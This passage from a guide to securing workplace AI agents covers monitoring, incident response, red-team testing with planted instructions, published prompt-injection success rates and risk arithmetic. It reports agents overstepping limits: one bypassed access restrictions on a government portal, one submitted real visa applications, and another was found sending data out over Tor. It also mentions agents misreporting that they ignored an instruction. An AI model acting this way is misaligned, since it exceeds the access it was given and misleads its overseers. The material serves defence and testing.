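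A hidden instruction in the invoice doesn't prove a hijacking. Goli wants records to show whether each input influenced a decision, but software can record only that the invoice entered the model's input before the call. Investigators can test the invoice's influence by repeating the task in a sandbox, say ten times with the invoice and ten times without it. If the agent tries to send the file only when the invoice is present, the invoice is very likely the cause. Dana could still have planted the instruction herself to make a theft look like a hijacking, so investigators also have to trace who sent the invoice.

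### Why alarms tuned to people misfire

Monitoring teams traditionally catch malicious insiders by looking for activity at odd hours, rapid access and unusually wide reading. An agent that reconciles invoices at two in the morning, opens 120 records in a minute and searches every shared folder may be doing its job. If the team keeps its old thresholds, the agent sets off alarms every night until somebody exempts its account, which also exempts anyone who hijacks the agent.

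Monitoring software that flags unusual account activity becomes worse at detecting misuse by employees when agents share their accounts. If an agent logs in as an employee and reads thousands of files at night, that activity becomes part of the account's normal pattern, and the employee could copy the files by hand without standing out.

The first step is therefore to separate the agent's activity from the employee's. Delegation tokens do this directly. Without them, a company has to rely on indirect signs. DTEX examined a laptop agent that simulates mouse and keyboard input, and found that its actions looked the same as a user's. However, the agent's program started a Python process, and DTEX could attribute whatever happened while that process ran to the agent. This method is specific to that product and would need adapting for others. For agents that run in a browser, ordinary web logs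 can show that an employee visited the agent's site, but not what they asked for. Seeing the request requires inspecting the contents of web traffic, which raises the privacy problems discussed earlier.

Once the agent's activity is separate, the company can compare it with the agent's job instead of with human habits.

- **Records read per item of work.** If the agent normally reads three records for each invoice, 120 records are normal for 40 invoices and 900 are not. The ratio still works at year end, when a plain daily count would raise a false alarm.
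- **Departures from the registry entry.** A tool, data source or destination that the entry doesn't list should raise an alert the first time it appears.
- **A refusal followed by another route.** Goli describes an OpenAI agent that was researching government spending on medicines. It met access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files.
- **Weakened defences.** CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) deals with criminals who use AI agents to break in, but some of the advice also suits a company's own agents. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) lists alerts for security tools being switched off and for outbound connections that a system doesn't normally make.

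CISA also advises setting alerts for bursts of high-volume activity. These alerts are harder to use where legitimate agents produce bursts all day, unless the company sets a separate limit for each agent.

These comparisons suit an agent with one narrow job. A general assistant may summarise a contract in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon, so it has no stable pattern to compare against. Fixed rules about destinations and sensitive files are more useful for it than a learned baseline. Baselines also go out of date when a vendor changes the model or adds tools, so the company should relearn them after each change.

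### How many false alarms to expect

DTEX gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its methods. Buyers should ask a vendor for both, because even a small false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than a team can investigate. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and one task in 20,000 is a real incident, or about one a month. An alert that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would produce about 200 false alarms for every real incident. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would leave about 20, which a small team could investigate properly.

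A company can tolerate more false alarms if the first response causes little disruption. Pausing the invoice agent for twenty minutes delays some emails, whereas locking Dana out stops her work and implies that she is under suspicion. Software can therefore pause an agent automatically on evidence that would be too weak to justify suspending an employee.

Two of Goli's cases show how much detection time can vary. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour. In the Australian case, the agent got into the Services Australia portal on 18 June, but the agency wasn't notified until 10 September, 84 days later. Tor traffic stands out on most company networks, but an email from an invoice agent to an address that looks like a supplier's doesn't,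 so a company shouldn't expect to contain its own incidents within an hour.

### The order of a response

IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* advises planning how to stop an agent before deploying it. Many companies probably haven't done this. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, says that few organisations have updated their incident plans for AI, though he gives no figures. According to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, CISA is urging organisations facing attackers' agents to arrange authorisation in advance. The same preparation makes sense for a company's own agents, so that whoever is on duty at night is allowed to stop any of them without first contacting its owner.

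1. **Stop the agent.** Block its tool calls at the gateway, then cancel its queued emails, its scheduled jobs and any agents it started. At one call a second, an agent could make 900 more calls before a 15-minute token expires. Typing "stop" into the chat isn't enough, because the model may not obey. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling the agent's tools or switching to read-only ones, and prefers containment that the company can reverse. Read-only tools are a poor choice after a leak, since opening web pages can also leak data, as with the mail summariser.

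2. **Revoke its tokens and those it passed on.** The usual mistake is to reset Dana's password and assume that this has shut out the agent. In many systems, a token that the server has already issued keeps working after a reset, and the agent may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new ones. An agent with its own identity never used Dana's password in the first place. The responder should revoke the agent's credentials by name, follow the task number to any second agent, since revocation may not spread by itself, and then try an old token to confirm that the systems refuse it.

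3. **Preserve its memory and prompts.** Copy the saved notes, the standing instructions, the full conversation, the tool descriptions and the exact versions of everything involved. If a vendor runs the agent, ask it to keep its logs before they expire. Well-meaning staff often destroy this evidence by deleting the agent or reinstalling it. Questioning the agent in the same session is also a mistake, because the answers may go into its saved notes. If malice is possible, neither Dana nor anyone who could edit the agent should handle the evidence alone.

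4. **Find other users of the same tool.** Search the component inventory for the tool's version and the logs for the same sender, document and outside address. Removing a malicious plugin from Dana's laptop does nothing for the other thirty people who installed it. For a suspected supply-chain compromise, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling the plugin immediately and replacing any keys it could have reached. That list should include keys the plugin had access to but apparently didn't use.

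5. **Undo its actions.** Work backwards through the log, and check what other people or agents did with each change before reversing it. If the agent altered a supplier's bank details on Monday, restoring the old details on Thursday won't recover Tuesday's payment. A person or ordinary software should make the corrections, not the agent that caused the damage. The company also has to remove any planted text, including copies in the agent's saved notes, before the agent restarts.

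6. **Notify those affected.** For the leaked file, this means the suppliers whose prices it contains and possibly the police or a regulator. Notification comes last in this list because the company needs some facts to pass on, but legal deadlines can start as soon as it learns of the incident. A lawyer should therefore be involved from the first hour. Waiting until the investigation is complete is a mistake when a supplier could protect itself today.

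Nobody will know early on which of the four explanations is right, but the first three steps are the same for all of them. If Dana may have acted deliberately, the company should also suspend her own access, since a malicious employee can carry on without the agent.

### The ten practices from October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. It refers throughout to "super intelligence (SI) agents", but its definition of the term would cover even an agent that handles invoices.

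The practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though according to the document they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, whether or not those limits were stated. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that fits this definition. In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications,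 none of which the department processed.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and a footnote classifies actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. None of the four explanations for the leaked price file would therefore normally be a control incident. Dana directed the agent in two of them, an attacker directed it in the third, and a tool caused the harm in the fourth. The definition covers the fifth possibility, an agent that oversteps by itself, as the PocketOS agent did. The NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would seem to include a hijacking. A company should use the looser definition in its own plan, because it has to stop the agent and revoke its tokens either way.

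Most of the practices carry over to a company that only uses agents.

| Stage | Practice | Use for a company with an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Narrow permissions, a short list of network destinations and a quick way to stop the agent. Measures against copying the model itself are for developers |
| Prepare | 2. Response readiness | Severity levels, drills and an address where outsiders can report problems |
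| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Baselines based on the agent's job |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Logs that the agent can't change, and a check that the alerts still work |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | The log, prompts and saved notes, with the vendor's help for a hosted agent |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | The first two steps of the response above |
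| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Correct rule 12 before the agent sends another email |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Tell the suppliers and answer their questions |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | Depends on the law and on the data involved |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Usually less urgent than warning the tool's publisher and its other users |

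The guidance also defines a near-miss, a category worth adopting because companies that record only completed harm miss useful warnings. If a rule had blocked the email to the unknown address, nobody would have lost anything, but the attempt would still have shown that the agent was following a stranger's instructions.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies' guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. It also reports that Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that, because people can't read so much data. An ordinary company will be tempted to do the same with its logs. It can use a model to sort alerts, but fixed rules should still cover the few events that matter most,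 such as a change to the logging settings.

The guidance also recommends that executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is reasonable for restarting an agent after a serious incident, when the pressure to get back to work may be strong. But waiting for an executive to approve an emergency stop would give a hijacked agent more time to act.

### Who looks after the people harmed

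The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and coordinating with affected parties is one of its ten practices. But it addresses the organisation that runs the agent, so a victim still depends on that organisation to notice the problem, admit it and share the evidence.

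The summer's incidents support the complaint. Services Australia was not told about one of them for 84 days. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link its own agents to it until 20 July, according to Goli. The White House's new task force has said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports, and it is designing a process for them to alert federal officials. That process may help the government sooner than it helps companies whose data has leaked.

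Companies can close some of this gap through contracts. A buyer could require each supplier to report an agent incident within, say, 24 hours of discovering it, to provide the log entries that concern the buyer's data, and to name a person who can stop the agent. The buyer should expect to accept the same terms for its own agents. Members of the public whose records leak have no such contract, so they depend mostly on the operator choosing to follow the guidance.

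## Testing the controls and estimating the remaining risk

A company can attack its own agent to find many of the control failures that an incident would otherwise reveal, before anyone loses money or data. The results also provide some of the numbers it needs to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

This section's example is another of Dana's agents, which reads her mail and drafts payments but can't send email. Before any money leaves, a payment check compares each draft with the supplier records and the company's written rules.

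### Running the test

The company should test a copy of the deployment with the same model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards as the real one. The copy should use invented suppliers and a bank connection that moves no money. It should also have no route to the internet, because many agents got into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

1. **Choose the harmful outcomes.** Take them from the threat model, and word each one so that a system record can settle whether it happened. "A payment to an account outside the supplier records reaches the bank connection" works. "The agent behaves unsafely" would only start an argument.

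2. **Plant instructions in what the agent reads.** Testers put them in supplier emails, attached invoices and saved notes. Each asks for something harmless, such as a £1 draft to a test account. The testers run each attack several times, rewrite the ones that fail and try again, for as many hours as the company can afford. They also run the same tasks with nothing planted, to see how often the agent makes mistakes by itself and whether the safeguards stop it from doing its job.

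3. **Install a harmless rogue tool.** A developer writes a tool that works properly, then releases a new version that also copies its results to a test mailbox. This tests the company more than the model. Somebody should have questioned the tool before installation, or noticed the new version, or at least be able to find the extra copies in the logs.

4. **Ask staff to attempt misuse.** Give a few employees written permission and a goal, such as getting an invented supplier paid. At least one should work in accounts and know which amounts nobody questions. They should disguise their requests as ordinary work, as a fraudster would.

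5. **Measure the harm done.** For each run, record whether the agent attempted the harmful action, whether a control stopped it, whether the harm occurred, and how long it took somebody to notice and stop the agent.

Testers who score only the agent's text can underestimate or overestimate the risk. An agent may report that it ignored a suspicious instruction after it has already drafted the payment, or it may promise to obey the instruction and then fail to do so. Dehghantanha proposes measures that testers can calculate from records of the agent's actions, including an "Unsafe Action Rate" and a "Time-to-Contain".

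A company that builds its own agents can start with Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public set of tests for agents that use tools on untrusted data. It measures both whether attacks succeed and whether the agent completes its ordinary tasks. It won't contain the company's own payment rules, so the company still has to write the outcomes in the first step by hand.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If 200 runs with planted instructions produce four harmful drafts, the rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Four drafts are also far too few to show whether the payment check stops nine in ten harmful drafts. It is better to test the check separately on a hundred harmful drafts written by someone who knows its rules.

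### How NIST's testers went from 11% to 81%

Reusing last year's attacks is the easiest way to make an agent look more secure than it is. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, is the standard demonstration of this. NIST tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. Each scenario combined a legitimate task with a planted instruction to carry out a malicious one.

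NIST staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of the workspace tasks. They then tried those attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, so a high score couldn't come from fitting an attack to the test. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the company.

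NIST also warned against relying on averages. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five malicious tasks, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. The data theft succeeded less often than most but would do far more damage. Running a malicious script often succeeded and would also do serious damage. A company should therefore report each harmful outcome separately.

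The model is long out of date, so these percentages don't apply to current agents. The method still matters, because testing without new attacks would have given a figure of 11%.

### Current success rates

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the number of attempts, the attackers' preparation and the safeguards in use. Several of its tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves with practice. The main safeguard was a set of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

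PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark, covers more developers and uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from alarming results.

| Test and model | Attempts | How the attackers prepared | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 or 15 | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models | General filters, no injection probes | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% |
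| Anthropic: coding, Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models | Probes off, then on | 2.68%, then 0.39% |
| Anthropic: coding, Opus 5, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Shade practised for longer, with more varied attacks | Probes off, then on | 90.93%, then 18.21% |
| Anthropic: coding, Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | As above | Probes off, then on | 56.87%, then 12.80% |
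| Anthropic: operating a screen, Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | Shade practised on the 14 test cases | Probes off, then on | 0.07% both times |
| Anthropic: browser, Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | Testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 | No injection safeguards, then auto mode | 2.64%, then 0% |
| PromptArmor: Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 | 5 | PromptArmor generated attacks from real attack chains | Not given with the scores | 2.4%, 7.6% and 10.0% |

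The two Opus 5 tests used the same scenarios and number of attempts, but a better-trained attacker raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually can't practise on their target and risk detection with each attempt. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. The reasoning is weaker for a company that uses a popular agent with its standard settings, because attackers can buy the same agent and practise on their own copy.

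Fable 5.1's coding results revealed a fault that testing the model alone would have missed. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the product can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. VentureBeat had already reported that Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, and far more often in a browser. A buyer should ask which model handles flagged requests and test that model too.

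PromptArmor's margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra, at 7.6% (±3.8 percentage points), against Fable 5.2, at 10.0% (±4.2). Both did clearly better than the weakest model, Grok 4.5, at 91.4%. The weakest results are also relevant to anyone choosing a model on price.

OpenAI's results show why testers should report the type of attack along with the failure rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives two failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol from August 2026. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override its rules, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are planted in text the model reads. Dana's agent reads strangers' mail, so the higher rate is the relevant one. TechRepublic cautions that neither rate is the probability of a real breach, and GPT-5.6 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

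A public competition provides broader but less controlled evidence. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A company that runs a cheap model for minor jobs should therefore test it with attacks that have worked on the most resistant models.

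### When the score is zero

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of Claude Code's auto mode. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so a test that only counted obeyed instructions could have scored his attack as a failure.

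Even without Rehberger's result, zero successes in 720 runs would leave some doubt. As a rule of thumb, after n independent attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the runs covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If the repeats add almost no information, n is effectively 72 and the limit rises to about 4%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack that were tested.

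OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that look for unintended behaviour by the model itself. It similarly cautions that observing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Why single-attempt rates mislead

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

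1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 2%, ten attempts give about an 18% chance and 50 give 64%.

Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older test in which a strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repeating each of NIST's five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, although independent attempts would have made success almost certain. This is probably because some targets are easy to compromise and others resist nearly every attempt, so repeating an attack on a resistant target gains little.

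It also matters whether a developer counts attempts or scenarios. In the weaker coding test, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but Shade got through at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, 0.39% of attempts succeeded, and Shade got through in 11 scenarios. A company that runs one agent on one task wants to know whether its task resembles those 11, and it can't learn that from the percentage of attempts.

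### The accounts analyst's agent

All the inputs from here on are illustrative. They show how to do the calculation, and a company should replace them with its own.

Suppose Dana's agent reads 50 hostile messages a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of hijacking it. The chance of at least one hijack is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose also that the payment check stops 90% of the harmful drafts, regardless of which attack produced them. Each message then has a 0.2% chance of causing a harmful payment, since 2% × 10% = 0.2%. Over the year, the chance of at least one harmful payment is:

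1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The estimate is 9.5% rather than 6.4% (10% of 64%) because the agent could be hijacked more than once in a year, and each hijack is another chance to get past the check. The estimate covers only payments. If the company later let the agent send email, a hijacked agent could leak Dana's mail without going through the payment check.

If a harmful payment costs £20,000 on average, the expected loss is 50 × 0.2% × £20,000, or £2,000 a year. The same multiplication works for the other three threats.

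| Threat | Opportunities a year | Chance each goes wrong | Share the controls miss | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | 50 hostile messages | 2% | 10% | £20,000 | £2,000 | 9.5% |
| Mistake | 10,000 drafts | 0.1% | 10% | £1,500 | £1,500 | 63% |
| Dishonest employee | 1 employee | 1% | 50% | £200,000 | £1,000 | 0.5% |
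| Rogue tool | 5 tools | 0.4% | 50% | £60,000 | £600 | 1% |

The mistake row assumes 40 drafts a day over 250 working days. Its losses are small because most suppliers return an overpayment. A dishonest analyst knows what the payment check looks for and can repeat a fraud for months, so the table assumes she is more likely to succeed and would take much more. A rogue tool would steal data or credentials and bypass the payment check, so the 50% in its row refers to vetting and network limits.

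Hijacking has the highest expected loss, followed by mistakes, the dishonest employee and the rogue tool. Mistakes are the most likely of the four and cause the smallest single loss, while the dishonest employee is the least likely and causes the largest. A company that can absorb small losses should focus on expected loss, but a small firm that would be bankrupted by a £200,000 loss should look at the largest single loss first.

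The tests can supply only some of these numbers. We can estimate the mistake rate from clean runs and the hijack rate from runs with planted instructions. The staff exercise shows how much misuse gets past the controls, but not how many employees would try it.

Published refusal rates can't fill that gap. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious computer tasks when tested without its additional safeguards. Those requests included creating malware and carrying out surveillance, whereas a fraudulent payment draft looks much more like ordinary work. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 does, and an insider would try making such claims.

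### Where the calculation could be wrong

**Attempts are not independent.** Suppose the 50 messages are copies of one email, and there is a 2% chance that this email always works on the agent and a 98% chance that it never does. The chance of any hijack falls from 64% to 2%. But if the email works, all 50 messages succeed, about five harmful payments get past the check, and the company loses about £100,000 unless somebody notices in time. The expected loss is still £2,000, so assuming independence has little effect on the average but can greatly understate how bad one year could be.

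The 2% success rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and attackers adapt. If a better attacker reaches 20%, a hijack at some point in the year is almost certain, and the chance of a harmful payment rises from 9.5% to 64%. A tenfold increase is plausible, since Opus 5's rate rose about 34-fold when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Successful attacks would probably also attract more than 50 messages a year.

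**Controls can fail together.** The 90% figure holds only if the payment check works as well against a clever attack as against a clumsy one. An attacker who can steer the agent may also keep the amount below the approval limit and copy the wording of a real invoice. If the check stops only half of the drafts from successful hijacks, the chance of a harmful payment is about 39%. One control can also weaken another, as when Anthropic's filter for hacking sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

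The 1% and 0.4% base rates in the table are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has good figures for how often employees misuse agents, and counts of malicious skills in marketplaces don't show how often a careful company installs one. For these two threats, a company will learn more by asking how much one event could cost and which control would limit the loss than by refining the probability.

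Even if every other assumption held, sampling error would leave the chance of a hijack anywhere from 22% to 92%, because the 95% interval from the 200-run test is 0.5% to 5%.

### Changing one input tenfold

Several inputs are very uncertain, so the company should vary each one by a factor of ten and see how the ranking changes. The starting estimate of the expected loss from all four threats is £5,100 a year.

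| Change | New expected loss for that threat | New order | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack rate falls from 2% to 0.2% | £200 | Mistake, employee, tool, hijack | £3,300 |
| Hijack rate rises from 2% to 20% | £20,000 | Hijack, mistake, employee, tool | £23,100 |
| Wrong drafts rise from 0.1% to 1% | £15,000 | Mistake, hijack, employee, tool | £18,600 |
| Attempts by employees rise from 1% to 10% | £10,000 | Employee, hijack, mistake, tool | £14,100 |
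| Malicious tools rise from 0.4% to 4% | £6,000 | Tool, hijack, mistake, employee | £10,500 |
| The payment check misses everything instead of 10% | £20,000 for hijacks, £15,000 for mistakes | Hijack, mistake, employee, tool | £36,600 |

A single tenfold change can put any of the four threats first, so the original ranking isn't a sound basis for ignoring the rogue tool. Two threats depend on the same payment check, and the last row shows that its complete failure costs more than any of the other changes. The company should therefore test that check more thoroughly than anything else, and should be wary of spending less on it just because hijacking succeeds only 2% of the time.

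### Accept, reduce or refuse

The company should begin with the largest single loss. If Dana's employer couldn't survive losing £200,000, a low probability doesn't make the deployment acceptable. The employer has to cap the loss with something outside the model, such as a monthly limit on total payments, or refuse to connect the agent to payments. Without that connection, the agent could still prepare a list of invoices for Dana to pay by hand.

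An organization should not deploy an agent that it can't test or stop. If a vendor forbids testing with planted instructions, the customer has to rely on the vendor's own figure for how often the agent resists them.

If the company can bear the largest loss, it can compare the expected loss with the benefit. Suppose the agent saves £30,000 of staff time a year. That exceeds the total in every row of the table except the last, so whether to accept the risk depends on whether the payment check works. The company could also phone each supplier before paying a new or changed account, at a cost of £3,000 a year. If the calls stopped 90% of the remaining hijack losses, they would save £1,800 in the original example, which is less than they cost. If the payment check failed, they would save £18,000 and reduce the total to £18,600, or £21,600 with the cost of the calls included. The calls are therefore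 worth paying for in case the company is wrong about the payment check.

An agent can harm others as well as the company that uses it. A supplier may lose money if its bank details leak, and it can't consent to a risk that nobody mentioned. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should record these losses too. That person should be accountable for them and shouldn't be the manager whose budget gains from the time saved. The record should state the inputs to the risk estimate, who supplied them and when the acceptance expires.

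Six months is a reasonable limit, but models change faster than that. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results in September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the system card for its successor. The following events should trigger an earlier review:

- a new model or fallback model, or a change to the safeguard settings;
- a new tool, permission or source of outside text;
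- a higher payment limit or any change to the payment check;
- a published attack on the agent or one of its tools;
- an incident or near-miss, including one at another company that uses the same agent;
- a count that contradicts an assumption, such as 50 hostile messages by the end of March.

After changing one tool, the company can reuse the planted emails, the rogue tool and the misuse requests, rerunning only those that the change could affect. It should also have somebody write new attacks each time, because an agent that passes the old ones may have improved only against those.
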